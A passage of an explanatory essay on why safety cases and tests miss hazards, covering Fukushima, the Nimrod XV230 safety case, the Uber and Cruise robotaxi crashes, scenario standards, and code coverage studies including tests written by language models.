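That condition failed at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011. A very large earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down automatically and emergency diesel generators started, as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 meters high hit the site, which was protected against waves of about 6 meters. The water flooded generators, electrical panels and some backup batteries. Much of this equipment was in basements.

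The plant was designed with several layers of protection, but most of them needed electricity. Without it, operators lost most of their cooling and many of their instruments, and they struggled to open the vents that would relieve pressure in the containments. Three cores melted, the overheated containments leaked, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the reactor buildings. The containment was supposed to be a separate barrier, but the flood that led to the melting also deprived operators of much of what they needed to protect it.

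Tsunamis were a known hazard at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, but it had not strengthened the plant's defenses by 2011. An analyst who had never thought of tsunamis could have found the plant's vulnerability to flooding by asking what would happen if the basements filled with water, whether from the sea, a river or a burst pipe.

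One generator at the sixth reactor kept running. It stood on higher ground and used air for cooling, so it didn't depend on the seawater pumps the wave had wrecked. Operators used it to cool both the fifth and the sixth reactors, and neither melted down.

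## The Nimrod safety case, where the hazard was on the list

The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated the height of a dangerous tsunami three years before one struck. The loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 is a clearer example of a known hazard that nobody dealt with, because the aircraft's safety case had a numbered entry for the fire risk that almost certainly destroyed it.

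On September 2, 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013) described its last minutes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to an oil and gas conference. Within 90 seconds of refueling in the air, the crew had two warnings almost at once, one of them for a fire in the bomb bay. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, and a minute later a camera operator reported flames behind the engines on the right side. The pilots sent a mayday and turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. They could not have controlled the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic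 extinguisher.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialized in aviation, to investigate the wider causes. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after a two-year inquiry. In its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

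### Fuel beside a hot pipe

Nimrod crews could shut down an engine in flight and restart it later with hot air piped from another engine through the cross-feed duct. The duct ran through the bottom of a bay where leaking fuel could collect, close to a tangle of fuel pipes with many couplings that could leak, according to *Risk management* in the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The hot pipes reached about 400 degrees.

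The manufacturers created this danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979, and made air-to-air refueling a permanent feature in about 1989, which made fuel more likely to escape.

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fire. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refueling, and next most likely from a leaking coupling. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it, and BAE Systems, which had absorbed the Nimrod's makers, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the uncertainty is mostly about the fuel, because every source that Haddon-Cave considered viable needed the hot duct to start the fire.

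### What happened to hazard H73

The Nimrod safety case listed the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73. Three organizations worked on the case between 2001 and 2005, and all three missed the danger.

| Organization | Its job | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | List and assess the hazards (phases 1 and 2) | Left 40% of hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Check BAE's work and settle the remaining hazards (phase 3) | Signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully, then rated H73 "Tolerable" |
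| QinetiQ, a defense technology company | Advise independently | Signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports |

The two percentages overlap, since H73 counts toward both. BAE had therefore left between 40% and a little under 70% of the list unfinished. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work.

Leaving an entry open is honest, because it shows the reader that a hazard still needs attention. But Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The company later accepted full responsibility for failings in work on the safety review between 2001 and 2004, and apologized for them, in a statement included in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into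 loss of Nimrod XV230*.

The project team then rated the outstanding hazards on a basis that Haddon-Cave called inadequate and unrealistic. This arguably made the record of H73 worse, because changing its status from "Open" to "Tolerable" meant that nobody had to come back to it.

Assessors can treat even a catastrophic fire as tolerable if they think it unlikely enough. George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". Army Technology reported that he admitted a higher grade would have been correct and would have led to further action. A news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates this grading to a meeting in August 2004.

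The reviewers should have caught the error. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the task without enough supervision, and it had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent someone with too little briefing to the critical handover meeting. Three reviewers who each independently catch nine errors in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, but they would miss one in ten if the second and third trusted the first and didn't look.

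The item premise, that the designers have dealt with each listed item, was therefore false. The completeness premise was also doubtful, since Haddon-Cave wrote that a proper safety case would have identified the fire risk from air-to-air refueling as well. But saving XV230 didn't require adding that risk to the list. If engineers had treated H73 by keeping hot air out of the duct whenever fuel could be near it, nothing there would have ignited escaped fuel, whatever its source.

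*Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher also had a written hazard analysis that inspectors had accepted. It made physically impossible claims about how fast meat cooled and didn't consider the handling of bought-in products, where the fatal mistakes happened. A longer list of hazards would have helped the butcher, whereas the Nimrod's engineers mainly needed to finish assessing the hazards they had already listed.

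### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the people involved did such poor work because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm what everyone believed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights his description of it as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people dug up old design documents instead of analyzing the aircraft afresh.

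Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year and has a fault that destroys an aircraft once every 500,000 hours on average. The fleet has a 55% chance of flying for 30 years without losing an aircraft to that fault. If the fault dates from a modification made only 12 years ago, the chance of no such loss so far is 79%. The Nimrod's manufacturer had made refueling a permanent feature only about 12 years before work on the safety case began, and by then the air force was using the aircraft more heavily.

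The 30-year record also contained warnings. Nimrods repeatedly leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to accept the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave said this should have been a wake-up call.

He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganization at the Ministry of Defence. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a 1998 report in which an airworthiness team warned that staff were overstretched and that resources were shrinking while demands grew. Officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The ministry's logistics organization then had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Baber told the inquiry that he felt abandoned when the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted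 that such pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and his colleagues but did not excuse them.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them. He wanted the armed forces to produce safety cases themselves instead of outsourcing them, and to keep them short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that their authors would start from the danger instead of the conclusion. A new name probably does little by itself, since people can fill in a risk case just as carelessly. His call for an independent airworthiness authority seems more important. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority. DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support organization, says the authority provides independent regulation and oversight of military flying.

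In his 2013 speech, Haddon-Cave called safety work that consists of documents, colored diagrams and PowerPoint slides "paper safety". He recommended a "questioning culture", in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you prove it?". For H73, even asking which hazards were still open would probably have been enough.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks safety cases themselves are part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. She wants analysts and reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

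The instruction can change what engineers look for, so two of them could report their findings truthfully and still reach opposite conclusions. An engineer who has to show that H73 is tolerable might search the accident records, find no earlier fire of this kind and stop. One who has to show that it is intolerable would look for fuel leaks near hot pipes, and the Nimrod had leaked many times.

Leveson also worries that a safety case leads regulators to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it, when regulators ought to be adversaries. Andrew Rae summarized this view in *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list thread among safety engineers about an article in that newspaper. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't have the same problem. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer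 reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases, and pointed out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems. This experience is useful but isn't strong evidence, because people who share a bias would have trouble noticing it.

The Nimrod case supports Leveson's argument only in part. The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway is a good example of confirmation bias. But QinetiQ's representatives didn't read the reports at all, which is a different failure from reading them selectively. Telling them to look for danger would have helped only if they had then read the reports.

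Critics have also used the accident to claim more than Haddon-Cave did. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites his report for the claim that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident. In his executive summary, Haddon-Cave blames this particular safety case, which he called the best opportunity to catch the design flaws. He wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them.

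### Separating risk from confidence

Safety-case researchers have conceded part of Leveson's criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

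Some of the remedies are older than the Nimrod inquiry. In *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003) complained that many safety reports tried to present a favorable picture of a site and described its safety arrangements without arguing that they worked. They recommended the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a strong argument needs rebuttals, the circumstances in which its claim would fail. A rebuttal for H73 might have been "unless fuel escapes during refueling". Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed countercase applies a similar idea on a larger scale.

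*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting a safety case in two. The safety argument would cover only the system, its hazards and what the engineers did about them. A separate confidence argument would give the reasons to believe the safety argument. The paper argued that mixing the two produced long, rambling documents in which weaknesses were easy to overlook, and noted that Haddon-Cave had found many of the same problems.

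The confidence argument attaches to the safety argument at three kinds of link:

- from smaller claims to a larger one: are the smaller claims enough?
- from the argument to its context, such as the hazard list: is this the right list, and can we trust it?
- from a claim to its evidence: does the evidence really support the claim?

At each link, the writers have to give reasons for confidence, identify the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and explain why those gaps are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit.

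Suppose the safety argument had rested on the claim that a fire at the duct was improbable because there had been none in 30 years. The confidence argument would then have needed to show whether that record was good enough. Haddon-Cave found that nobody had monitored trends in fuel leaks or analyzed past failures of the duct, and both gaps would have been assurance deficits. Hawkins and colleagues recommend asking how likely the missing analysis would be to count against the claim if someone did it. For an old aircraft with a history of leaks, that would have been quite likely, so there was good reason to do the analysis.

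This would have directed attention to the right place, but the people who write the safety argument may also write the confidence argument, with the same bias. A second document can also go unread as easily as the first.

Hawkins and colleagues express the confidence argument in words and leave any quantification to others. This caution seems justified. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence would be trustworthy in practice. The inventors of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment or a comparison with past systems.

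### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There doesn't seem to be any study showing that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers haven't established whether most other safety activities work or are worth their cost either.

The evidence is limited and comes mostly from experience and opinion. Conlin and colleagues thought that safety cases prompted a lot of useful thinking when regulators first introduced them to an industry, but that this thinking could later stagnate. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries and noted criticism that they had sometimes encouraged a "tick-box" approach. They suggested that hospitals might do better to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that those risks are acceptable. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*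 (2018) adds that little was known even about what safety experts thought of safety cases.

Accident statistics are unlikely to show soon whether safety cases reduce accidents. An industry that averages one major accident every ten years should expect two in 20 years, or one if safety cases halved the rate. But even if they had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one accident or none. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases after a disaster, along with new rules, equipment and managers, so it would be hard to tell which of these had helped.

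Individual accidents don't settle whether safety cases work either. Supporters can say, as Haddon-Cave did, that the Nimrod had a bad safety case and that a good one would have saved it. He was probably right, but if supporters credit the method for every success and blame the people who applied it for every failure, no accident can count as evidence against safety cases.

An experiment with reviewers would be more practical. Researchers could hide an untreated hazard like H73 in a realistic safety case, ask one group of engineers to confirm that the system is safe and another to show that it isn't, and count how many in each group find the hazard.

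## The Uber crash in Tempe and the pedestrian outside the categories

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The Nimrod's safety case had an entry for the fire risk, but Uber's software made no provision for people crossing a street away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was.

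The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

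The software labeled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label usually came with a goal. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to predict where the object would go next. Objects labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

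Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
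| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But each time the software gave her a new label, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was walking steadily from left to right. The lanes were 13.6 feet wide, and someone walking at 4.5 feet per second would cross one in about three seconds. Two positions a second apart would have shown where she was heading.

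At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software had a label for pedestrians, but it did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from the movement of someone it consistently labeled as a pedestrian, but it never gave Herzberg that label.

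### The brakes, the operator and the company

The missing goal was one of several causes. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before responding to an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as the software allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

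Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 meters per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been going 30 to 35 mph at impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast.

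The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

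The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

It also blamed Uber's safety management for contributing to the crash. The self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and a second person in the car might have noticed that the operator wasn't watching.

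An experimental system will have gaps, so the danger depends largely on what else can catch its mistakes. An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg even though the software could not identify what she was doing.

### A longer list or a safer default

Uber later added "crossing away from a crosswalk" to the list of pedestrian goals. This change alone would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the software applied pedestrian goals only to objects it had labeled as pedestrians.

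A new label for people pushing bicycles might have helped, but the next person might be pushing a wheelchair or a shopping cart, or carrying a ladder. Each new label covers one kind of pedestrian, and the developers would probably learn about many of the others from near misses or crashes.

The software did have a label for everything else, "other", but it treated objects with that label as stationary. This is a dangerous default on a road, where an unidentified object may well be moving. A safer rule would have kept an object's history whatever its label, and slowed the car for anything in the road that it couldn't identify or whose label kept changing.

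If the car had started braking gently 3.9 seconds before impact, at 2 meters per second squared, an ordinary rate for a car approaching a red light, it would have reached Herzberg's path about a second later than it did, at about 23 mph. She might have been clear of the car by then, and if not, she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

A car that slows for every unknown object will also slow for plastic bags and clouds of steam, and the car behind may hit it. Other drivers had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these cars had braked unexpectedly, but unnecessary hard braking would surely add to the number. This risk is a reason to slow early and gently rather than ignore the object.

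Uber made several changes at once, so its test doesn't separate the effects of the two repairs. It replayed the crash with software from September 2018, which included the new goal, kept the tracking history and braked without delay. This version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Keeping the history seems the more valuable change, because it also helps with objects that nobody has thought to name.

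### Known and unknown scenarios

Developers can shorten the list of situations a car must handle by restricting where and when it drives. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, including the roads, area, speeds and weather. In Tempe, Uber's domain covered mapped routes on city and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not in heavy rain or snow.

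Mill Avenue on a dry night was inside this domain. A domain restricts the setting, but people can still do unexpected things within it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, where they would meet fewer surprises and have more time to respond.

Carmakers' older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Under that standard, a car counts as safe if it works as intended. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash, so an analysis of faults could easily have missed the problem. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because the software can't interpret what the sensors detect or because its specification left something out.

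ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the developers know of the scenario and the car handles it | Area 2: the developers know that the scenario can make the car behave dangerously |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has thought of the scenario, but the car would handle it | Area 3: nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would behave dangerously |

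Developers must evaluate the risk from area 2 directly and show by statistical testing that the risk from area 3 is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One common scenario can therefore be more dangerous than a thousand rare ones.

After release, developers must keep monitoring the cars on the road. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether their risk estimate at release was accurate.

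This is an advance on safety cases that implicitly treat the risk from anything unlisted as zero. But *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but provides no way to measure how many unsafe scenarios there are or how often they occur. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) explains that developers using neural networks can't anticipate every rare case on an open road, yet have to determine how much those cases add to the risk.

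Herzberg's crossing doesn't fit neatly into area 3. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them on a closed course with motorized dummies. The company knew about the hazard, but its software didn't account for it. "Known" has to mean known to the people who design and test the software. Otherwise, a hazard could count as known when it is on one team's list but missing from another's.

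### Counting surprises

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, is a standard for writing safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that each requirement comes with a list of prompts that developers should consider so that they don't miss something important. UL calls these lists non-exhaustive and expects developers to add to them. It also describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

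Because the lists may be incomplete, the standard also requires developers to track surprises, meaning events that contradict the safety case or that its writers didn't anticipate. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a blog post by Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, explains the reasoning. If people are really looking for surprises and rarely find any, surprises will probably stay rare in the near future. Software engineers have used similar methods for decades to estimate how many bugs remain.

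Koopman thinks there are too many rare situations to deal with one at a time. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that this could defeat the strategy of driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on. A presentation by Koopman (2018) illustrates the problem with two imaginary cars. Each has one unsafe surprise per million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

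| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

Both cars have about 1,000 surprises during the test, but car A's developers see each kind about ten times, while nearly every surprise in car B is new. Repeats suggest that a search is nearly complete, as overlap between two hazard workshops does, so car B probably has the worse problem despite the similar total. A developer should therefore track the share of surprises that are new as well as the total.

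The illustration doesn't prove that real roads are like car B. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, meaning a pattern in which many rare events add up to a large share of the total. But there is good reason to expect a similar pattern on real roads. Koopman explained in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that a situation can be new even if everything in it is ordinary. For example, a car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then go, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around.

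Thirty ordinary features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, which is too many to test. Most of these make no difference to how a car should drive, so a well-designed system doesn't need a separate rule for each one.

Koopman adds that finding a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. He cites a March 2026 article in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. School buses are a known hazard, so in this case the item premise failed.

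For rare situations, robotaxi companies employ remote assistants whom a car can contact when its software is uncertain what to do. This is a default for cases outside the list, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help and there is time to give it. Uber's software alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to prevent it even though she was already in the car.

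### Arguing from the driving record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can use evidence that Uber didn't have: crash rates over millions of miles without a human driver. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million such miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have on the same kinds of roads. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, showed a reduction of about 90% in serious-injury crashes.

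A crash counts in these figures whether or not anyone had thought of its cause, so the driving record includes risks that are missing from any list of scenarios. It also shows that a car doesn't need a complete list of scenarios to be safer than a human driver, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. Koopman accepts that developers don't have to catch every rare situation, only enough of them that people are willing to live with the remaining risk.

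The record is weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 90 million miles, so even 127 million miles is too few to compare death rates with much confidence. The record also covers earlier software and the cities where Waymo was already driving. And miles driven one car at a time provide little evidence about failures that affect a whole fleet. A remote assistant can easily advise one car, but not hundreds at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets while waiting for help.

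Waymo's published method uses more than the driving record. Its 2023 safety case covers hazards from the car's hardware and software, its behavior on the road, and how the company runs the service. In 2025 Waymo added guidelines for approving new software, which require a new judgment about the remaining risk for each release. This makes sense because the old software's record is only indirect evidence about the new version.

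Some critics think that even a good safety record is not enough. Koopman calls a reduction in total harm only the starting point in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the objection that a drug company can't excuse a death in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. He finds the arguments on both sides compelling. The objection is mainly about who should answer for a particular death. A company with an excellent average safety record can still owe an explanation for a hazard it knew about and didn't fix.

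### After the first impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The robotaxi could hardly have avoided the first impact, but the dragging that followed was a separate hazard. The software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact. After a minor side impact, moving out of traffic is usually sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash. Braking for a person and clearing the road are both reasonable rules, but the combination injured someone who was already under the car. A test that ended at impact would not have revealed this failure of the combination premise.

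Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after similar crashes. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that staying still can also be unsafe, because a car that stops when it can't handle a situation may block an ambulance or a fire engine. They argue that current safety terminology wasn't mainly designed to cover this kind of harm.

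## Software covered by tests and software covered by proof

Developers can count the lines in a program, unlike the situations a robotaxi might meet, so they can measure what share of the lines their tests have run. This share is called code coverage, and people often take a high figure as a sign that the tests would find most faults.

### Five lines of code

Suppose an insulin pump should give four units of insulin if the patient's blood sugar is above 180 or the patient is about to eat, and otherwise none. A programmer writes this, with a typing error in line 4:

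```
1  def dose(sugar, eating):
2      units = 0
3      if sugar > 180 or eating:
4          units = 40
5      return units
```

There are several kinds of code coverage:

| Kind | What it counts | Tests that reach 100% here |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Lines that the tests run | Sugar 200, not eating |
| Branch (or decision) coverage | Outcomes of each decision, here "yes" and "no" at line 3 | The first test, plus sugar 100, not eating |
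| Condition coverage, in its strict form | Combinations of the conditions within each decision | Sugar 200 and sugar 100, each with eating and not eating |

The first test runs all five lines. If it checks only that the program finishes without crashing, it passes even though the pump has given ten times the right dose. The four tests in the last row would pass too. A line counts as covered once it runs, whether or not a test checks its result, so it can be covered when the item premise is false.

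A test that expects the answer 4 exposes this error at once, but checking answers doesn't catch every error. If the programmer had typed 280 instead of 180 in line 3, tests with blood sugars of 300 and 100 would still give the right answers in all four combinations.

The program also has no rule for low blood sugar. Even with line 4 corrected, a patient with a dangerously low reading of 50 who is about to eat would get four units. Code coverage can't reveal the missing rule, because it measures only the share of the existing code that the tests run.

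### 31,000 test suites

High coverage could still be a good sign in practice if test suites (sets of tests) that run more code also tend to find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) checked this on five large Java programs in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They made 31,000 suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests, with 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on).

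To measure how good each suite was, they used a tool that seeds faults by making small changes to a program, such as reversing a condition or deleting a call. A suite detects a seeded fault if at least one of its tests fails on the changed program. They counted the share of all seeded faults that each suite detected, and the share it detected among faults in the lines it ran. The second share measures how thoroughly a suite checks the code it runs.

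The table shows how closely each measure followed statement coverage, without adjusting for the size of the suites. A correlation of 1 means that suites with higher coverage always did better, 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation means that suites with higher coverage tended to do worse.

| Program | Lines of code | Correlation, all seeded faults | Correlation, faults in lines the suite ran |
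|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 283,845 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 724,089 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 178,018 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 125,659 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 80,462 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The correlations between coverage and faults found are mostly high, but bigger suites run more code and find more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations always fell. They were generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7) for all seeded faults and low (under 0.4) for faults in the lines the suite ran. For Joda Time they dropped to essentially zero, while for Apache POI the correlation with all seeded faults stayed between 0.46 and 0.85.

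Stricter kinds of coverage predicted faults no better than line coverage did. This is awkward for aviation, where a US standard requires a measure similar to strict condition coverage for the most critical software. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that measuring coverage can show which code needs more tests, but that high coverage doesn't mean the tests are good.

I think this conclusion is right, though the experiment has limits. The study left out any seeded fault that the developers' full set of tests missed, on the assumption that the change was harmless. This removed up to 35% of the seeded faults in a program, possibly including some of the hardest to find. The suites also rarely reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier studies had found a benefit. Developers usually reach untested code by adding tests, so comparing suites of equal size may hide part of coverage's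 effect. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, later returned to the role of size and proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals represents a particular fault.

### Checks, bugs and tests written by AI

Later results are mixed. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues used the development history of two real systems and found a moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness in one and a strong correlation in the other. Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between effectiveness and the number of assertions (the statements in a test that check a result), according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The pump example would lead us to expect this, although larger suites also tend to contain more assertions.

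A record of checks can also be wrong about whether anyone ran them. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, an automatic check before software ships, that gave a passing result for checks it had never run. The paper covers nine cases in which a weak claim turned into a stronger one. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the mistake.

AI models now write many tests, and researchers usually judge these tests by their coverage. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs, giving the models either the buggy or the corrected version of each piece.

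When the models worked from correct code, some kinds of coverage helped predict which model's tests would catch real bugs, even among suites of equal size, which disagrees with the 2014 result. When the models worked from buggy code, coverage was unreliable. A likely reason is that a model reading the pump program may treat `units = 40` as the intended dose and write a test that expects 40. That test would check the result, but it would pass only while the bug remained. Coverage was therefore informative about how well tests would catch mistakes in future changes, but much less so about whether they would find mistakes already in the program.

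### Neuron coverage

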